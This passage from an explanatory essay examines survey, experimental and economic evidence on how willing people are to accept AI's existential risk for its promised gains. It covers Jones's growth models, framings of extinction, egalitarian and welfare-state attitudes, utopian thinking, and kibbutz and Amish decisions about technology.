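| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Scoring death at 0 and an average American life today at 6 shows why. If γ is 2, doubling a person's income raises the score to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and unlimited wealth can't raise it above 7. Someone choosing once between today's life and unlimited wealth should therefore refuse any risk of death above one in seven. If γ is 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the highest acceptable risk is one in thirteen. But if γ is 1, there is no ceiling, so unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and economists usually use values of γ above 1.

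In a second model, Jones assumes a single immediate risk and compares AI with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. He also adds the possibility that AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the deaths | Unlimited wealth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
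| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer life matters far more than wealth because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. In the model, deaths and discounting together reduce the value of the future by 2 percent a year. Halving the death rate cuts this to 1.5 percent, which makes the future a third more valuable, enough on its own to justify a 25 percent risk of extinction. On these assumptions, great wealth justifies only a small risk, and a large one is justified only if AI is expected to greatly extend life.

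Caring more about the future doesn't always lead to caution in Jones's calculations. With much less discounting, the highest risk worth taking for unlimited wealth alone falls to about 3 percent when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because every later generation would also live longer. These figures again assume that society must choose now or never. Jones notes that delaying may be better for as long as safety research can lower the risk.

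In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) later estimated how much society should pay for that research. He calculates that avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than a year's national income per person. In most of his scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1 percent of national income every year on reducing the danger, even if future generations are given no weight.

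The first model also implies that the poor should be more willing to accept risk than the rich. If γ is 2, an American with half the average income should value a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption, and would gain from using AI even at a 2 percent annual risk. One with twice the average income should value it at 13 years' consumption and refuse even a 1 percent risk. The seven-country experiment on AI regulation partly supports this. Putting safety first mattered less to people in the poorer countries, but it also mattered less to well-paid professionals, the opposite of what Jones's model implies. Perhaps these professionals expect to gain more from AI, or think it less dangerous.

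### What a utopian future does to people's view of extinction

Jones's calculation treats a disaster certain to kill a tenth of humanity as equal to a one in ten chance that everybody dies. He acknowledges that many people feel the second is worse. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested a closely related intuition.

Psychologists asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. The psychologists then asked those participants whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, but only the third outcome ends the human future. Participants who thought the second difference was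 greater therefore saw extinction as uniquely bad.

Some participants read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including the possibility of recovery after a partial catastrophe. Others read that if humanity survived, it would go on to a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share in each group who judged extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order:

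| What participants read | British sample | American sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| A reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| A description of a utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The rise from 23 to 77 percent in the British sample is large, and the American sample and the students showed the same pattern. About half of the British rise came with the reminder alone, so part of the explanation is that people had not been thinking about the future. Only the utopian version stated that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, and this may have influenced some answers.

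Both sides of the dispute over Bostrom's paper can cite these results. Without a prompt, most people focus on the deaths of those now alive, much as Bostrom does in his model. When they think about what would come afterwards, many change their minds.

The experiment measured how bad people think extinction is, not how willing they are to risk it. Utopia followed automatically if humanity survived, so nobody had to accept any danger to reach it. People who expect such a future have more to lose, which gives them a reason to be more careful. In Bostrom's bargain, the far better life comes only through the dangerous technology. The prospect of utopia could therefore make people bolder or more cautious, depending on whether they think there is a safer way to reach it.

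### As safe as flying?

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94 percent of whom wanted AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. A passenger's risk of dying on a flight is about 1 in 30 million, and around 150 people die in commercial aviation accidents each year. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, writes that experts' estimates put AI's risk at least 4,000 times higher, and compares that risk to five large airliners crashing every day.

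The article does not explain how he calculated the figure, and its numbers are in different units. The aviation risk is for one flight, while the experts' estimates, from 2 to 12 percent, are for a catastrophe at any time before 2100. Dividing 2 percent by 1 in 30 million gives 600,000, but this compares one flight with about 75 years of exposure to AI. A person who took ten flights a year for those 75 years would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of dying in a crash. If the AI catastrophe killed everyone, a 2 percent chance of it would be about 800 times the risk of dying on any of those flights.

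The five airliners suggest that Noetel was comparing expected deaths per year. Four thousand times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year, or 45 million by 2100. A 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that killed a little over a quarter of humanity would have the same expected toll. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the ratio would be about 14,000. So 4,000 is possible, but it depends on an assumed death toll that the article doesn't state.

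On any of these calculations, the experts' estimates are at least hundreds of times above the standard that people say they want. However, the aviation figure is based on real crashes, while the AI figure is based on judgments about something that has never happened. Some respondents may also have been thinking of driverless cars or medical software when they asked for AI to be as safe as flying. They were also not asked to weigh that standard against the benefits that might be lost by meeting it.

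### Offering people the bargain

The same survey asked about trade-offs, which are better evidence of how people weigh the promise against the danger. Half of the Australians would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. By Bostrom's simplest calculation, the 20 extra years alone would justify a risk of up to 33 percent. Some respondents may not have believed the offer, as seems to have happened with "absolute" opponents of GM food. Others may object to risking other people's lives, however good the odds.

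Noetel also reports that 80 percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Under Bostrom's basic assumptions, launching at once with a 5 percent risk gives a life expectancy of 1,330 years, while the ten-year delay gives about 1,094 because many people would die while waiting. Launching at once would still be slightly better with realistic death rates. Most Australians preferred the delay, though they might have answered differently if the question had promised them many centuries of life.

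It is hard to know how many people would value such a promise. A commenter on *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a post about public opinion, compared several studies of life extension and pointed out that more people wanted it when the question guaranteed good health. Questions that mentioned ages of 80 or 90 may have reminded people of illness and mental decline. Bostrom raised the same problem about judging the value of old age by what it is like today.

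People's general attitude to risk probably matters as well. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a survey in which people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Each extra point was associated with about 0.2 points more agreement that AI should be developed further. The link was clear, but the questions were about AI in general and didn't mention any chance of extinction, so the results don't show how large a risk the most risk-tolerant people would take.

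The web page *should we build asi* lets visitors vote on a bargain almost identical to Bostrom's. Building superintelligence would bring a 90 percent chance of a world in which nobody is ill, people live as long as they want, and everyone is richer than today's richest person, but also a 10 percent chance that every human dies. It gets built only if a majority votes yes, which is close to the consent that Häggström asked for. But the voters are whoever finds the page and chooses to vote, so the count cannot represent the public. The question also fixes the risk at 10 percent, so voters cannot choose to wait until it is lower.

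## Whether equality and shared gains make people more willing

The bargain on that web page promises health and wealth to everybody, not only to the technology's owners. That promise might appeal most to people who care about equality, or it might reassure anyone who expects a share of the gains or protection from the losses. Picturing an ideal society might by itself make people more willing to accept risk. Researchers have mostly studied these possibilities separately, and the best-known theory about egalitarians predicts that they are harder to persuade than other people.

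### Egalitarians and the fear of industry

In survey research, an egalitarian worldview is a preference for a society with few differences of rank, wealth and power. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people with this worldview are quicker to see industry as dangerous. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan explains their reasoning in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*.

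Douglas described societies along two dimensions. "Group" is how far people depend on one another instead of fending for themselves. "Grid" is how far sex, age, family or office determines what a person may do. People tend to notice the dangers that help justify the arrangement they prefer. Take the claim that a chemical plant is poisoning a river. Individualists tend to doubt it because they like free commerce, and the claim, if true, gives the government a reason to restrict business. People who favour a firm hierarchy also doubt it, because it implies that those in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians readily believe it because they already blame industry for unfair differences between people. Douglas and Wildavsky therefore saw disputes about risk as part of an "ongoing debate about the ideal society".

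The theory is about which dangers people fear, not how fearful they are in general. Kahan's example is a cattle rancher who resents government interference but expects his wife, children and ranch hands to know their places. He will probably dismiss the warming caused by his cows' methane but may worry a great deal that sexual misconduct will ruin society.

Wildavsky's doctoral student Karl Dake ran the first statistical tests, using surveys of people in San Francisco and Oakland. His measure of egalitarianism favoured the theory because two of its eight statements already expressed worry about technology. One listed "technological growth" among the things that hinder brotherhood, and the other called the misuse of scientific knowledge a very serious problem. Some of the correlation between egalitarianism and worry about technology was therefore built in. Kahan objects that Dake's separate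 scales let the same person score as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, in which case the theory makes no clear prediction.

Kahan and his colleagues replaced Dake's measures with two continuous scales, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Braman 2007) describes how they used worldviews to explain the "white male effect", the tendency of white American men to worry less about many risks than women and minorities do. In a study of 1,800 people, the influence of race and gender depended on worldview. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, makes a stronger claim on its website, that only white men who are both hierarchical and individualistic show the effect.

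This is decent evidence that values influence how Americans perceive risk, but it has less to do with shared prosperity than the word "egalitarian" suggests. Only two of the thirteen statements in the full hierarchy–egalitarianism scale mention how wealth is divided, and most of the others are about race, sex and the family.

### How large the effect is, and where it holds

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, who wrote *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998), is the theory's best-known critic. In a review of mainly European studies, he found that worldviews explained only about 5 percent of the variation in how people perceived risks. Some defenders blamed unreliable questionnaires, but correcting for that raised the figure only to 7 percent. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris asked a representative sample of 1,022 French people about twenty social and environmental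 risks and found that worldviews explained at most 6 percent of the variation.

To see how little this is, suppose people rate a risk from 0 to 100, and their ratings typically differ from the average by 20 points. Using worldviews to predict each person's rating would only reduce the typical error to 19.5 points. But even a predictor this weak can produce a difference between groups large enough that it could decide a referendum. If we split the population into the half whose worldviews predict more worry and the half whose worldviews predict less, about 57 percent of the first half would be more worried than the median person, compared with 43 percent of the second.

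Sjöberg also gave Dake's original scales to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. Egalitarianism correlated at 0.36 with concern about the dangers of technology, accounting for 13 percent of the variation, and at 0.59 with concern about racial injustice. The second figure is suspiciously high because Dake's egalitarianism scale itself includes a statement that racial injustice is a very serious problem. Sjöberg concluded that worldviews accounted for only a small share of the variation in how people rated risks.

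Kahan accepts Mary Douglas's point that his scales have an American feel, and he suspects they would work poorly if researchers simply translated them. He sees no reason why a Swede or a Brazilian should react as an American does to a statement about "welfare cheats". He also expects people with the same worldview to see different things as dangerous in different countries. For example, a hierarchist in England need not share an American hierarchist's view of guns.

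That is a sensible answer to the complaint about translation, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If both the right questions to ask and the dangers people fear can vary by place, a defender can explain away a failure anywhere. The safest reading is that egalitarian Americans have tended to worry more about industrial and environmental risks, and that elsewhere the link is weak or unproven.

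### Why AI may be an exception

For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in the spring of 2021, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and region. They measured egalitarianism, individualism, general aversion to risk, and techno-scepticism, which is discomfort with new technology and distrust of its developers. Then they asked whether AI would benefit the respondent and society, whether people should use it and manage it carefully, and whether the government should regulate it.

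More egalitarian people expected more personal benefit from AI and tended to support its use more, the reverse of the usual pattern for new technologies. This held even for autonomous weapons. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. A loan applicant, for instance, might hope a computer would ignore her accent and address. They point out that AI developers increasingly worry that automated decisions will instead reproduce existing bias.

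The table shows how much of the variation in each answer their statistical model explained, with all four values included as influences and with their influence removed:

| Answer | Values included | Values removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27% | 13% |
| AI will benefit society | 26% | 11% |
| People should use AI | 47% | 46% |
| People should manage AI carefully | 24% | 9% |
| The government should regulate AI | 20% | 8% |

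Values therefore helped explain how much benefit people expected, but they did almost nothing more to explain support for using AI, probably because the model already included expected benefit. The figures cover all four values together, and much of the difference may be due to techno-scepticism, which is close to a dislike of AI.

The link between egalitarianism and support for AI may also partly reflect a tendency among some respondents to agree with whatever they read. Such people would have looked egalitarian, individualistic, cautious and favourable to AI all at once. Individualism and aversion to risk did predict more support for AI, although individualists and egalitarians usually disagree about technology and cautious people usually dislike it. Removing inattentive respondents changed the results very little, but that would not remove people who read carefully and like to agree. Techno-sceptics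 were less supportive, so a habit of agreeing can't explain everything. The survey also predates ChatGPT.

A much larger study suggests that there may be no general rule about egalitarians and AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries, who were asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Of those who gave an opinion, 57 percent said it was good. The researchers sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their views on AI, and then looked at what separated supporters from critics within each group.

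Support for redistribution was associated with a less favourable view of AI among secular, cosmopolitan liberals, many of them in Canada and Sweden. But religious traditionalists who wanted strong social protection were among the groups most favourable to AI, at 60 percent. People in four countries with unusually high support for redistribution (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) were more favourable still, at 66 percent. Egalitarians in Sweden may associate AI with profits for large companies and those in Bangladesh with better public services, but the survey did not ask about either.

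These results are exploratory. Flanders and Nungsari found no reliable link between redistribution and views of AI within the religious group, so they have not shown that the same value has opposite effects in the two groups. When they sorted people in three other ways, the link varied between groups in only two. They also measured support for redistribution with only four questions, whose answers were not very consistent with each other. Only the result for general optimism about science and technology held up in every check. In most groups, people who thought science made the world better also viewed AI more favourably, but the strength of this link varied. A one-standard-deviation difference in optimism went with a 17-point difference in favourable views of AI among the secular liberals and a 5-point difference in another group.

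The eleven groups differed little, ranging from 49 to 62 percent positive. Differences between groups accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation between individuals, so wanting a more equal society is a poor predictor of whether someone welcomes AI.

### Protection and a share of the gains

Wanting equality is different from expecting to benefit from it. A woman who wants generous unemployment pay may want it because she has none, which gives her more to fear from a new machine than someone who already has it. The idea that protection makes people accept technology is about people who are already protected.

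Sweden is the standard example. In a 2017 European Commission survey, about 80 percent of Swedes had a positive view of robots and AI, compared with 61 percent of people across the European Union. Swedish workers who lose their jobs usually get income support, retraining and help from councils that employers and unions run together. The employment minister, Ylva Johansson, told *The New York Times* that year that the government would protect workers but not jobs.

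The 19-point gap fits her explanation but doesn't establish it. Swedes are also rich, well educated and used to digital services, and their economy depends on exporters that must keep up with foreign competitors. Any of these could make robots more welcome. People can also like robots and still worry about jobs. In the European survey, about seven in ten people agreed that robots and AI steal jobs, which means many of them must also have viewed robots positively. This weakens the common contrast between Sweden and the United States, where 72 percent of adults told the Pew Research Center in 2017 that they were worried about machines doing many human jobs.

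Most research on automation and the welfare state is about whether the threat of automation makes people want protection, not whether protection makes them more willing to accept automation. Thewissen and Rueda, in *Automation and the Welfare State* (2019), found that European workers in routine jobs, which are easier to automate, were more in favour of redistribution. This does not show whether they would welcome automation if they got that redistribution. In Spain, Gallego and colleagues found in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022) that workers who feared being displaced by machines were not much more likely to ask for compensation, but wanted the government to slow the technology down.

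American evidence points the same way. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people who were optimistic about AI accepted that some jobs would disappear and favoured education, job retraining and financial help for workers who change industries. This correlation could arise because a safety net makes people optimistic, or because optimists see no need for anything stronger than retraining. If the second explanation is right, retraining will appeal mostly to people who already accept the technology.

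How much benefit people expect from AI predicts their support for it better than their views on welfare policy do. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey, people who expected AI to benefit themselves or society were much more willing to see it used, but expected benefit made much less difference to whether they wanted it regulated. Benefit to society mattered more for AI that automates work than for AI in general, which is consistent with people caring whether others share the gains. The direction of causation is uncertain here too, because the researchers assumed that expected benefit leads to support, but people who like AI for other reasons may also expect more benefit from it.

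The same survey suggests that few Americans had thought much about who would gain. About 45 percent expected AI to benefit them, and about 45 percent expected it to benefit society. The public's two answers did not differ by a statistically significant amount for any of the six uses of AI in the survey. People in manual jobs saw more benefit than others in AI that automates work, possibly because they were thinking of jobs other than their own.

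People's reactions to ChatGPT after its launch differed by occupation. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.8 million Twitter posts by 1.6 million users in 117 countries during its first two months. People whose jobs use programming and mathematics joined the discussion earlier and were more positive, while those whose jobs depend on writing joined later and were more sceptical. The overall tone became more critical mainly because sceptics joined, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds.

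This fits the idea that people welcome what they expect to profit from, though programmers also tend to like new software. Users from more individualistic countries were more negative, so money was not the only influence. Some programmers may also have misjudged their interests, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code.

### An experiment on who gets the money

The clearest test would give everyone the same description of an AI system and vary only who profits from it. One group might read that a warehouse robot's profits will go to the company's shareholders. Another might read that the profits will fund an equal yearly cheque for every resident of the town. If 40 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second accepted the robot, the 15-point difference would be the effect of the cheque. A third group would need to read that the same cheque will go only to the study's participants,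 so that researchers could tell whether people liked sharing the profits or just liked being paid.

Flanders and Nungsari have proposed, but not run, an experiment of this kind. It would vary who owns an AI, how its benefits are distributed and how much human oversight it has, while keeping its capabilities the same. The AI Policy Institute's question about data centres came closer to a test than most polls, but the alternative that reduced support for a ban included both help for workers and safety rules, so we can't tell how much the help mattered. Sweden's nuclear referendum had a similar problem, because the option with public ownership also had the largest party's support.

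Sharing the gains from a technology plausibly makes people more willing to accept it, and a good deal of correlational evidence fits this, but the size of the effect is unknown. A result about warehouse robots also might not apply to superintelligence, because sharing the gains makes a technology fairer but doesn't make it safer.

### What imagining a better society does

In *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, Kashima and Fernando describe three functions of utopian thinking, taken from the sociologist Ruth Levitas. The first is criticism, in which people compare their society with an ideal one and notice where it falls short. The second is change, in which people treat the ideal as a goal to work towards. The third is compensation, a form of escape in which people enjoy the dream without trying to change their society.

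In experiments that Kashima and Fernando summarise, Fernando and other psychologists asked American online workers to write about their "ideal or best possible society". Compared with a control group, they became less satisfied with their actual society, less inclined to defend it, and more willing to take part in efforts to change it. Their wish to escape did not increase. Describing utopia before present society increased people's engagement more than the reverse order, perhaps because the comparison draws attention to what needs fixing.

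In surveys in Britain and America, people who often think about ideal societies were more willing to act, but they also scored higher on escapism. The writing exercise may be too short to affect escapism, or people who already want to escape may be drawn to utopias. Intentions that people report minutes after writing a paragraph are stated preferences and may not last.

The kind of utopia also matters. In another study, participants read about either a "green" utopia, where people had just enough to share so that nobody lived in poverty, or a prosperous science-fiction utopia, where everyone had access to material wealth. Kashima and Fernando include robots and AI among the typical features of the second kind. Participants rated the green society as warmer, fairer, freer and more equal, even though the science-fiction one offered wealth to everyone. Those who liked the green utopia were more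 motivated to change society and more likely to donate to the Sierra Club, an environmental charity. Liking the science-fiction utopia was not related to either, though an environmental charity may not be an obvious choice for people who prefer that kind of society.

A follow-up experiment suggests a reason for the difference. The green utopia made people more committed to protecting the environment than the science-fiction one did, partly because it strengthened their belief that ordinary people could help bring it about. Anyone can contribute to a green utopia by planting trees or eating less meat, but a technological one may leave the public with no part to play, because only specialists can build something like an advanced AI. Soviet citizens who believed in atomic-powered communism, for example, could not build or inspect a reactor.

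People's ideal societies are also more modest than utopian writers often assume. Kashima and Fernando cite a study by Hornsey and colleagues, who asked people in 27 countries how much freedom, equality of opportunity, technological progress and other good things an ideal society would have. On a scale from 0 to 100, the national averages ranged from 61 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico. If most people don't want the maximum of everything, promises of unlimited wealth may attract them less than the people making those promises expect.

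In *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice*, the philosopher Martin Sand (2024) offers a modest defence of technological utopias against critics who say they ignore politics and serve corporate interests. He argues that theories of justice usually take scarcity and mortality for granted, and that a good technological utopia makes us ask whether they must. This is useful for philosophers, but in public debate a promise of abundance can make the division of gains seem unimportant. Even if machines made goods nearly free, people could still disagree about who controls the machines.

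### Utopians on the right as well as the left

People often associate utopian thinking with the left. *Utopianism and Politics* (Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven surveys of 1,413 people in the United States and Australia between 2015 and 2023. Participants rated statements such as "I often think about what an ideal society might look like" from 1 to 7, and each survey's average was between 4.1 and 4.8.

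Americans at both ends of the political spectrum scored about half a point to a full point higher on utopian thinking than those in the centre. In Australia, scores fell by about 0.14 points for each step to the right on a seven-step scale. Fernando and colleagues also saw signs that utopian thinking had begun to rise on the Australian right, but the evidence is thin because only 32 of the 630 people in the two latest surveys placed themselves in the two most right-wing categories. Politics, age, gender and survey date together explained only 5 percent of the variation in scores in America and 9 percent in Australia.

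A right-wing utopia may be a return to a better past, real or imagined, as the Luddites' utopia was. Someone with that ideal could be strongly utopian and still want to keep out new machines. The questionnaire measured how often people think about an ideal society and how much they approve of doing so, not whether their ideal is equal or technologically advanced.

These experiments did not test whether a utopian ideal makes people more willing to gamble with their safety. Participants were not asked whether they would accept a dangerous technology, and those in the experiment on utopia and human extinction were not asked to run a risk either. The experiments showed that utopian thinking makes people less attached to things as they are, which could lead someone to campaign for AI or against it.

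### The kibbutz and the Amish

Two communities built on shared ideals have had to make decisions about machines. Jewish settlers founded the first kibbutz, a communal farming village, in Palestine around 1910. For decades kibbutz members owned nearly everything in common and had similar living standards whatever work they did. They voted on important matters in a general assembly and left the details to elected committees. In *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018), the economist Ran Abramitzky describes this equal sharing as a form of insurance.

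A kibbutz member whose job a milking machine took over could move to other work without losing income. Members also believed in living by their own labour, and machines let them produce more without hiring outsiders. They mechanised their farms readily, and in 1965 Kibbutz Hatzerim helped found Netafim, which became a leading maker of drip-irrigation equipment. This is roughly what Marx expected of a community that shared its work. But the kibbutz founders were also short of workers and keen to modernise, which might have been enough to make them adopt machines even without equality. Many kibbutzim later hired outside workers for their factories, and those workers did not get a member's share.

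Kibbutz members were more suspicious of machines in the home. They argued over private kettles, and later over television sets, because people who could drink tea or watch television in their own rooms might stop coming to the communal dining hall. After a debt crisis in the 1980s, most kibbutzim gave up equal pay, so their members lost the insurance that had made machines harmless to them individually.

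The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, treat this kind of question as central. The sociologist Donald Kraybill describes their methods in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* and other books. Each congregation of about twenty to forty families has its own rules, the *Ordnung*, for technology, dress and conduct. Ministers propose changes, and baptised members, both women and men, affirm the rules before communion, usually twice a year. A congregation may let people try a device and forbid it later if it seems to do harm.

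The Amish mostly fear harm to the community rather than physical harm. Many are allowed to ride in a neighbour's car but not to own one, because car owners could easily live and work far from one another. Many congregations forbid a telephone in the house but allow a shared one in a shed outside. They reject grid electricity but permit batteries or compressed air, and one congregation may forbid a machine that the next allows.

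Amish families also protect one another from loss, rebuilding a neighbour's barn after a fire and helping to pay medical bills. Yet they refuse many machines that kibbutz members welcomed, so mutual protection does not by itself make people accept technology. The Amish are also not egalitarians in the survey sense, since only men can be ministers.

Members of kibbutzim and Amish communities could vote on a machine that would change their own lives, and reverse the decision if they regretted it. Those who disagreed could leave, but a person who left a kibbutz gave up a share in nearly everything they had helped to build. Amish people choose as young adults whether to be baptised, and most do, but a baptised member who later leaves over a forbidden car may be shunned by their own family.
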